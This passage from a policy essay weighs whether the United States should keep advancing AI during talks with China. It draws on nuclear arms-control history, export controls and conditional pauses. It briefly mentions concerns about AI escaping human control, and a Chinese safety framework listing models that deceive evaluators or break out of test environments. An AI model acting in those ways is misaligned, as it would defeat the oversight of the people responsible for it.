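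Trump is less interested in leverage. Two days after his September summit with Xi, he said he would rather not combine efforts with China on AI (Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He had also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). He sounded more open after Shenzhen, saying that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026)).

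David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, thinks slowing down would achieve nothing. He said on Fox News in September that China had "already rejected" a slower pace and that the United States could not verify a Chinese promise, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right about verification, no agreement on the pace of development is possible, and the leading power might as well keep advancing.

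The events of spring 2026 give Bessent's view some support. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model, had led officials to discuss reviving an emergency channel for AI. An American advance therefore helped start the talks, but it's less clear that it moved China, because the United States may have been the reluctant side. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the earlier dialogue with Beijing, and that they hadn't seemed very interested until Mythos appeared.

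American leverage also depends on how much Chinese leaders want what the United States has. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that China sees several races and cares most about using AI in areas such as manufacturing and robotics. If so, a longer American lead at the frontier would put limited pressure on Beijing. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doesn't believe China cares so little about the frontier. He said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

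### How the same advance looks from Beijing

The main objection comes from the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state that arms only to protect itself makes other states less safe. They arm in response, and all of them may end up in more danger although none wanted a fight. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

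Offensive and defensive capabilities are hard to tell apart in AI. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote of the same model that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". A Chinese official could also make Bessent's argument that a lead is the best defence, and point to the break-in at Hugging Face.

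A leader that speeds ahead during talks makes the follower suspicious and may find its own advance hard to give up later. Once a state has a new weapon, its armed forces plan around it, and the other side wants to develop its own version before it accepts any limit. In AI, paying customers would also resist giving up the advance.

If the follower would race at full speed whatever the leader did, the security dilemma matters less, and the leader gains nothing by holding back during talks. In several past nuclear negotiations, one side kept building, and the outcomes varied considerably.

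### The bomb tests of 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks before setting up a system of control.

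On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the US military exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another under water. The tests had little to do with the negotiations, since the Navy mainly wanted to know how ships would withstand an atomic attack. Secretary of State James Byrnes had warned months earlier that they could harden the Soviet position. Truman postponed them by about six weeks, officially so that members of Congress could attend. The delay moved the first explosion from a month before Baruch's speech to two weeks after it.

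The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* wrote that the test had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament. The United States also kept making bombs, and its stockpile grew from about nine in mid-1946 to about 50 two years later. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition in the Security Council then defeated it.

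The tests probably didn't decide the outcome. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Baruch's plan asked him to let in foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, so he would very likely have refused without the tests too. But the tests made it easy for Soviet diplomats to question American sincerity, and the United States could have waited a year to collect the information about ships.

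### Multiple warheads, 1969 to 1972

The case of MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) is worse for the leader because a deal looked more achievable. MIRVs are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968, when the Soviet Union had tested nothing comparable. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

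In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge President Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union suspend new deployments of strategic weapons. American negotiators offered a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs that month, but they required on-site inspections, which the Soviet government had long refused. The Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but not testing.

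Each offer favored the side that made it. The American offer would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing what the United States had already tested. The Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing while the United States stopped building. Neither side could have checked what the other's factories were making. In June 1970 the US Air Force put its first Minuteman III missiles into service, with three warheads each. The Navy's Poseidon missile, which usually carried about ten, followed in 1971.

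The agreement on offensive weapons that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them a year or two later, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. By the late 1970s American planners feared that these missiles could destroy most US land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully.

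This case also shows that a country can keep deploying a weapon after the main reason for it has gone. The United States had justified MIRVs largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two leaders signed on the same day in 1972, restricted such defences to a couple of sites on each side, yet the US Air Force went on to install 550 Minuteman IIIs.

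The two countries may not have been able to agree on a ban. The Soviet military wanted MIRVs too, and a test ban would have left it permanently behind. But the American lead lasted about five years, and afterwards both countries were easier to attack.

The ABM Treaty is evidence for the other side. Nixon kept building an American missile defence system during the talks, arguing that the Soviet leaders would have no reason to accept limits if he stopped. Historians still argue about how much this mattered. The circumstances were also much easier than with MIRVs, because the American system was unfinished, satellites could see the large radars that such defences need, and both countries doubted that the defences would work well enough to justify their cost.

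### The missiles that NATO offered to trade

From the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no land-based missile of similar range. On 12 December 1979 its ministers agreed to pursue two tracks at once. The United States would install 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983. It would also offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons on both sides, and the results would affect how many missiles NATO needed.

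Formal talks began in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of the same class. The Soviet Union refused and kept adding SS-20s. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, but both governments rejected it. West Germany's parliament approved the American missiles on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day, after the first parts had arrived.

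The talks looked like a failure for over a year, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. They resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side let the other's inspectors watch.

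People who favour negotiating from strength often cite this treaty, with some reason. NATO went ahead with its deployment, and the Soviet Union then accepted roughly what it had rejected in 1981. How much the missiles contributed is disputed, because Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. A leader more like his predecessors might have held out for years.

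### Why the 1979 decision ended in a treaty

NATO told the Soviet Union four years ahead what it would deploy, when, and what would make it change the plan, so Soviet leaders could see how their own choices would affect the deployment. In 1946 no Soviet concession would have stopped the American nuclear tests at Bikini. In 1970 the American offer on MIRVs required inspections that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse, and the United States began deploying them two months later.

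The missiles were also easy to trade. Inspectors could count them and watch crews cut them up or blow them up. MIRVs sat inside the nose of a missile, so a ban was easiest to check before anyone had tested them, and the United States had already tested its own before the talks began. A finished AI model is closer to a MIRV than to a Pershing. A satellite can't see it, and a company that deleted one would still have the people and methods to make another.

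A bigger problem with using the INF Treaty as a model for the United States today is that the Soviet Union was ahead of NATO in medium-range missiles, so NATO's deployment narrowed a gap instead of widening one. The Soviet Union kept extending its lead during negotiations and ended up facing American missiles that could hit its territory within about ten minutes. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this history that they should build more powerful AI first and negotiate afterwards.

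The treaty also came eight years after NATO's decision. Followers in AI have recently been months behind, and a 16-month walkout like the one that began in 1983 would span several generations of models.

### Export controls at the negotiating table

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly for the American side. The large US delegation wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated this as an academic question and quickly turned to American export controls, which had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

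Soviet negotiators had a similar reason to distrust a test ban on weapons that only the United States had tested. Despite their own distrust, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Like the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, this agreement covers how governments use AI and doesn't require either country to give up any progress, so the leading country can sign it without slowing down.

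The Commerce Department's chip rule, issued on 16 November 2026, put the same dispute in front of the two presidents. It took effect on the day they met in Shenzhen, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The department's export control office, BIS (2026), announced that Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Bessent, who leads the talks with China, also heads Treasury.

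Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold reported in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by current standards. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, though many American companies are exempt.

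Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. If the rule removed all of it, China's own research would slow by about 13% under Gan's assumptions about compute, and its catch-up time in his example would rise from 12 months to just under 13. Zhipu's delayed releases suggest that the effect on particular companies may be larger.

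China's commerce ministry objected that the restrictions "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called them "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also urged the United States to return to dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report. The report added that the dispute might affect the first meeting of the new AI dialogue.

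Xi went ahead with the summit. He welcomed Trump at the airport, and the Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by NDTV, thought Chinese officials blamed divisions within the administration for the curbs and saw Trump as their best hope of stopping more. This is modest support for the claim that a country can keep advancing during talks without consequences. But China could still retaliate later by withholding rare earths and other metals such as gallium. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, a day after an earlier round of chip controls, and suspended the ban a year later.

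A government can announce, apply and withdraw the rule, and the other side can see whether it has done so. The same was true of NATO's missiles, but it isn't true of a better AI model. The United States could offer to relax the rule if China accepted inspections of large data centres. But the administration attached no such offer, and Anthropic, which wants controls for the sake of leverage, proposes no concession to China either, since its recommendations all aim to widen the lead.

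An offer would also reduce the leader's advantage, and China might value the offer less than Americans assume. Bessent said on 20 November that China was placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy, while it builds up its own industry, according to The Straits Times. Congress could also limit what the president can offer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the remote access loophole, though the Senate had not passed it by May.

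The rule is provisional for now. The Commerce Department is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, nine days after the current trade truce between the two countries runs out.

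## How the side that is behind uses talks to gain time

A follower can benefit from talks that never produce an agreement. During the talks, the leader may postpone sanctions or rule out an attack to avoid disrupting them, and it may slow its own programme as a sign of goodwill. Meanwhile, the follower's engineers keep working, so if the talks collapse, the follower is closer to its goal than when they began.

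Gan's payoffs show how strong the temptation to stall becomes if the leader halts first. The follower gets 1.0 in a race and 2.5 in a mutual pause, so it has good reason to sign a pause agreement while both sides are racing. Once the leader has stopped for the talks, the follower gets 3.2 by continuing, which is 0.7 more than it would get by signing. By stopping first, the leader has removed the follower's main reason to sign. This holds only if the follower thinks it can advance alone fairly safely and expects the leader to stay stopped. But the follower need not stall for long, since it gains most in the first months of a halt.

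### Negotiating for side effects

In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out that governments often negotiate for what he called side effects, meaning results that don't depend on reaching an agreement. They may want to keep in contact, learn about the other side, spread propaganda, impress third countries, put off violence or deceive. Many of these aims are harmless, and a government can pursue them while also hoping for a deal.

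In 1956 the Soviet Union used negotiations to deceive Hungary. On 3 November Soviet officers met Hungary's defence minister, Pál Maléter, to discuss withdrawing Soviet troops. They arrested him during the talks, and the Soviet army attacked Budapest the next morning.

*False Negotiations* (2015), by Edy Glozman, Netta Barak-Corren and Ilan Yaniv, studies parties that negotiate without wanting an agreement. Such a party has to avoid both a settlement and a breakdown for which others would blame it. In *Words of War* (2025), the political scientist Eric Min examines talks during wars between states over the past two centuries. He argues that since 1945, outside pressure to negotiate has led more warring governments to enter talks without intending to settle, often to rest and regroup.

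To the other side, stalling looks much like hard bargaining. Historians usually have to judge which it was from what the negotiators did and what they said afterwards, when many had reputations to defend. This problem also affects the nuclear cases below.

### The Soviet Union before its first bomb

After the Soviet Union blocked the American plan for international control of atomic energy, the United Nations commission that had debated it met on and off until July 1949. The Soviet programme moved quickly in those years. Its scientists started Europe's first nuclear reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted for the American plan. In May 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked, and in June the first Soviet reactor for making plutonium started up in the Urals. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

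The talks probably did little to help the Soviet Union gain time. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history, describes a Soviet programme whose speed depended largely on finding uranium and building reactors, with a great deal of help from spies. The United States did not slow its own bomb production for the talks, and it had no firm plan to attack the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union mainly gained a platform to call for a ban on a weapon that only the United States had.

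American officials also overestimated how long talks could stay deadlocked before the Soviet Union had a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had suggested that the Soviets might need 20 years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Asia Society article on the AI race cites the four-year American monopoly as a warning against expecting a technological lead to last.

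### Iran and the plant at Isfahan

In September 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, gave Iran until 31 October to account for nuclear work it had hidden. Ten days before the deadline, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections, and the Europeans helped keep the matter away from the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions.

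Iran kept building a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium concentrate into the gas used for enrichment. It didn't regard the first suspension as covering this work, and a second agreement covered it only in November 2004. Hassan Rouhani, who had led the Iranian side, said in a speech published by an Iranian journal in 2005 that Iran was installing equipment at Isfahan while the two sides talked in Tehran. He said a calm atmosphere allowed Iran to finish, and that it had suspended work only in areas where it had no technical problems left to solve.

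This comes close to a confession of stalling, but Rouhani had a motive to exaggerate, because he was defending his record against hardliners in Tehran who accused him of giving too much away. The suspension also held Iran back, since its enrichment machines stood idle for about two years. In the spring of 2005 Iran offered to limit the number of machines, but the Europeans, under American pressure, would accept no enrichment at all.

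Iran restarted Isfahan in August 2005 and enrichment early in 2006. It had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by 2013, when Rouhani, by then president, accepted an interim deal. Iran made some progress at Isfahan by talking with the Europeans, but it made far more progress after the talks ended.

### North Korea under the Agreed Framework

In June 1994 the US government was pressing for sanctions against North Korea, and the Pentagon had drawn up plans to bomb its reactor site at Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and brought back an offer to talk. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut its working reactor and stopped building two larger ones, with inspectors on site. In return the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, with its allies, two modern power reactors by about 2003.

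North Korea avoided the sanctions and the bombing, and over the following years it secretly bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. This gave it a possible second route to a bomb, hidden from the inspectors at Yongbyon. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, later wrote that Khan had supplied nearly two dozen enrichment machines. American officials confronted North Korea about the programme in October 2002, and the deal collapsed within months.

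Accounts differ on how far the secret programme had got by then. A couple of dozen centrifuges can't make a bomb, but they can serve as models for thousands more. In 2010 North Korea showed about 2,000 to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Hecker argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that the United States made things worse by abandoning the framework. The three frozen reactors could eventually have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and the two larger ones were never finished. North Korea made its first bombs from the plutonium that the deal had locked up. The Americans were also slow to keep their side of the deal, and workers poured the first concrete for the promised reactors only in August 2002.

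### The last tests before the test ban

From January 1994 to August 1996, negotiators in Geneva worked on a treaty to ban all nuclear explosions. France had stopped testing in 1992, but in June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that it would carry out up to eight more tests and finish by May 1996. French officials wanted to check a new warhead and collect data so that computer simulations could replace tests. In August 1995, France also declared that it would support a ban with no exception for small explosions. It carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, despite protests around the world. It signed the treaty in September 1996, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled its test site.

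China kept testing nuclear weapons during the negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. It carried out four tests in 1995 and 1996. The last was on 29 July 1996, the day it announced a moratorium starting on 30 July. Western analysts think the tests helped it design smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles.

Some diplomats suspected that China was timing its concessions in Geneva to suit its test schedule. Until June 1996 it insisted that the test-ban treaty should permit "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which almost no other country supported. But some of its objections were substantive. It feared that the United States would use inspections to spy, and it won a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve each inspection. China had also carried out only 45 tests by the time it stopped testing, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so an earlier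 ban would have left it much further behind. It signed the treaty in September 1996, but neither country has ratified it.

France and China both used the talks to finish the tests they wanted, and then signed. A follower that stalls may therefore still be willing to reach an agreement. But France and China could each say which test would be their last. A Chinese AI developer could not easily name a model after which it would be content to stop, so if China promised to sign once it had caught up, the signing date would keep slipping.

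### Why a freeze looks like a trap

In each of these cases, the follower could argue that an early freeze would have left it permanently behind. *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race*, a blog post from the consultancy Enodo Economics, argues that the same is true today and that neither the United States nor China will sign anything that locks in the other's advantage.

Jake Sullivan has said that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap. According to the Los Angeles Times article that quotes him, China has often claimed to be behind in order to win easier terms, and officials in Washington now think that agreements on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on hacking disadvantaged American companies. Each side therefore has reason to suspect a tactic, whether the other is asking for time to catch up or proposing that both stop today.

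Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked about the calls to slow down, warned against "confrontation and vicious competition" and urged open and inclusive development. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that a senior Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantage to hold others back on the day Amodei published the essay.

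According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), an editorial in the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown only once the gap had grown. This is unfriendly but close to what Amodei proposed. A report in the same newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), presented American supporters and opponents of a slowdown as sharing the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that each company wanted the others to slow down but none would really do so.

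None of these statements rules out a slowdown. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the foreign ministry had responded to Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead but had taken no position on any way of pacing development. Beijing's public statements therefore don't support David Sacks' claim that China had "already rejected" a slower pace, though he may know of private ones.

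### Reasons for China to wait

An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China has an economic reason to delay, because it would be accepting a ceiling just as its advantages begin to matter. China can connect data centres to its fast-growing electricity grid with less political resistance, while local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

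Chinese companies are also gaining customers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers, the American share of usage has fallen from around 70% to about 30% in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of a word), against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the article, American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could win customers there too.

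Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told The New York Times that it was "just a matter of time" before China overtook the United States. Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* repeated the remark in December 2026. A government that believes this has little reason to hurry in talks.

But delay may not help China. By November some measurements suggested that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, not closing as The Brussels Times assumes. Huawei's output of computing power may also be shrinking relative to Nvidia's. If Chinese leaders expected to fall further behind, they would do better to settle early, because delay would weaken their bargaining position.

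How much a follower gains from talks also depends on what they restrain. The American programme is not slowing, so China can't use the current talks to catch up, as a follower could during a halt. It can hope for milder export controls instead. In the trade truce of autumn 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms on the list, and China suspended new controls on rare earths for the same period. The chip rule of November 2026 suggests that talks now protect China less.

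### Whether Beijing would slow too

China is less likely to stall if its leaders also fear losing control of AI, and its official guidance increasingly suggests that they do. The third version of China's AI safety framework, which a national standards committee released in 2026, lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments among the risks. On 1 September China's internet regulator called for vigilance about the last of these. But Zhao points out that the framework is guidance, and that no Chinese rule gives independent evaluators continuing access to a company while it trains a model. The Global Times column that quoted Ren also counts models that "could spin out of control" among the two countries' common enemies, and it proposes cooperation on safety testing.

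Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, rejects the claim that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said that only one or two Chinese labs share the American ambition to build AGI. Like Scott Kennedy, he thinks the Chinese government cares more about using AI in industry. He also said that China regulates AI more than Europe does, and that its internet regulator has checked over 700 models before release.

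These rules are weaker evidence than Graylin suggests. They mostly govern what companies offer the public, and he says they haven't slowed Chinese developers much, so they don't show whether Beijing would accept a rule that slowed them more. His account of Chinese priorities matters more. If he is right that China doesn't want to reach AGI first, it would give up little by accepting a limit on the most powerful systems, and it would have no great need to stall. It would also have little reason to admit inspectors in exchange for such a limit, particularly if it thinks the danger comes from American companies.

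The United States could ask Beijing whether it would discuss pacing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argued before the September talks that it would be foolish not to test this. Bessent had already discouraged the idea on 8 September.

### Telling delay from bargaining

A follower that only wants to gain time should be reluctant to accept anything that slows it down before the final agreement. Negotiators can look at whether it accepts interim limits, inspection and dates.

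| Case | Limits during the talks or deal | Inspection | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946–49 | None | Offered visits to sites it declared | None | Bomb in 1949 |
| Iran, 2003–05 | Enrichment stopped, Isfahan continued until late 2004 | Wider access for the IAEA | None for a final deal | Enrichment resumed in 2006 |
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Plutonium stopped, uranium overlooked | At Yongbyon | Reactors due around 2003 | First test in 2006 |
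| France, 1995–96 | At most eight tests | Accepted in the treaty | Tests to end by May 1996 | Signed and ratified |
| China, 1995–96 | None until 30 July 1996 | Accepted, with a high voting threshold | Treaty due in 1996 | Signed, not ratified |

The Soviet Union fails on nearly every count and France passes. Iran and North Korea are harder to judge, because both accepted real limits and let inspectors in but made progress on something the limits left out. Rouhani's account suggests that a better way to judge an interim limit is whether it stops the work the follower's engineers most need to do next. If the first agreement with Iran had clearly covered Isfahan, Iran would have gained much less from the delay. The signs can also mislead in the other direction, since China accepted no limit on its nuclear tests until the last weeks and then signed.

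The work that matters most to China today is probably learning from American models. A pledge to stop distilling them during the talks would be a large concession if the Institute for Progress is right that distillation shortens the American lead by six and a half months. American companies could partly check compliance from their own account records, without sending anyone to China, though resellers would make this harder. But Beijing denies the distillation, so it could hardly promise to stop it. It could more easily offer to let inspectors count the chips in large data centres, but that wouldn't slow anyone down by itself.

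Exchanging information is a much weaker sign. Experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices could show that both governments were serious about keeping their channel open. But a government playing for time could also agree to this, since it would give up nothing its developers need.

A demand in Chinese state-linked media could help test whether Beijing is using talks to gain time. On 30 August 2026 an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that the United States must prove its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The demand is unofficial but not unreasonable. The White House accord, which includes external auditors, partly meets it, but the accord is voluntary, so Beijing could fairly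 say that it falls short of a rule. If Chinese officials then name the change that would satisfy them, they are probably bargaining. If they keep replacing old conditions with new ones, they are more likely to be buying time.

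## Pauses that depend on the other side's restraint

A leader that can't tell whether the other side is stalling can protect itself with a conditional pause, which lasts only while a stated condition holds, usually that the other side has paused too. Governments tried several versions with nuclear tests during the Cold War, and six powers later negotiated one with Iran.

### Forms of conditional pause

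The leader can stop first and promise to stay stopped only if the follower also stops by a set date. Gan's example, in which the follower is six months behind, gives a rough idea of how much the leader would lose if the follower ignored the offer. A one-month halt would shrink the leader's capability lead by about 16%, and the leader would regain more than half of that loss within six months of restarting. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, the halt would shrink the lead by about 17%, but the leader would not regain any of it just by returning to its old speed.

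Alternatively, both sides can stop on the same day. The United States proposed something like this for battleships in 1921, when it offered to scrap many of its own if Britain and Japan did the same. The drawback is that nobody slows down until the governments have agreed on terms.

Either kind of pause can run for a short term and lapse unless both sides renew it. A government that changes its mind can then let the pause expire without breaking a promise, which probably makes the pause easier to agree to.

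Governments can also agree now to pause later, once AI reaches a danger threshold, a level of capability that both sides consider too risky to pass without better safeguards.

In an interim agreement, one or both sides freeze the most worrying work while diplomats negotiate the final text. A side that freezes more usually gets something in return.

### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that a state could slow an arms race by first making small concessions on its own. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard student peace group, that because rivals respond to each other's build-ups, there was hope of reversing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). It was a difficult moment to recommend restraint, since the Soviet Union had ended a three-year pause in nuclear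 testing about six weeks earlier.

Osgood set out his scheme the next year in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes his rules. A state should announce each step publicly before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other side to respond in some form. The steps should vary; a scientific exchange might follow a military concession, for example. The state should take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates, but keep making concessions for a considerable time even without an immediate reply.

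This last rule distinguishes GRIT from a conditional pause. Osgood wanted the state to persist because a suspicious rival needs time to believe what it sees. A state can safely persist only if each step is small. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy expert at Harvard, writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had changed.

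Those two requirements conflict in AI. If American developers slowed to three quarters of full speed for six months, the United States would lose about 17% of its lead in Gan's example, roughly as much as it would lose in a one-month halt. But Chinese officials would have trouble noticing such a slowdown, let alone being convinced by it. They would notice if the United States invited Chinese experts to watch safety tests or announced in advance that it would relax a particular chip restriction. These steps fit Osgood's scheme better, though neither would slow AI development.

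### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States and Britain were preparing theirs. The halt put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first arranged with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for scientists to meet in Geneva that summer to study how to detect secret tests.

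In August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once formal talks began on 31 October. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the West required the Soviet Union to set off no explosions that Western instruments could detect and to keep negotiating towards a workable inspection system. All sides hurried to finish their tests, and the United States fired a last series of small weapons in Nevada. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in September after the West ignored its halt, exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower kept to the suspension anyway, and none of the three countries tested again for nearly three years.

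The terms of the pause loosened over time. In 1959 Eisenhower extended it by two months while the talks were in recess, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to develop compact weapons (Time). That December he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. From then on, the pause depended on separate statements, with no expiry date and no inspectors.

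Weapons designers on both sides kept working. At Los Alamos, American scientists carried out 35 secret experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, to check that a weapon would not go off in an accident. The administration did not count these as tests, though Soviet officials might have.

The negotiators failed to agree on inspections. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States suggested 20 on-site inspections and the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960. France, an American ally outside the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet diplomats complained that the West was benefiting. In July 1961, as a crisis built over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in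 about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of around 50 megatons, on 30 October.

The Soviet Union must have spent months preparing so many tests while its delegates were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but did not begin its own atmospheric series until April 1962. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country could not keep its best scientists ready for experiments that might never happen, and that he would not again accept a moratorium without inspection. Western instruments had detected the first Soviet explosion almost at once, but they had not revealed the preparations.

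### Kennedy's offer of 1963

Kennedy nevertheless offered another uninspected pause 15 months later, this one narrower. On 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and added, "We will not be the first to resume." The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* quotes him cautioning that this declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty, though he hoped it would help achieve one.

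The Soviet Union did not test in the atmosphere either, and within days Khrushchev also ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. On 25 July, American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, that Kennedy's speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

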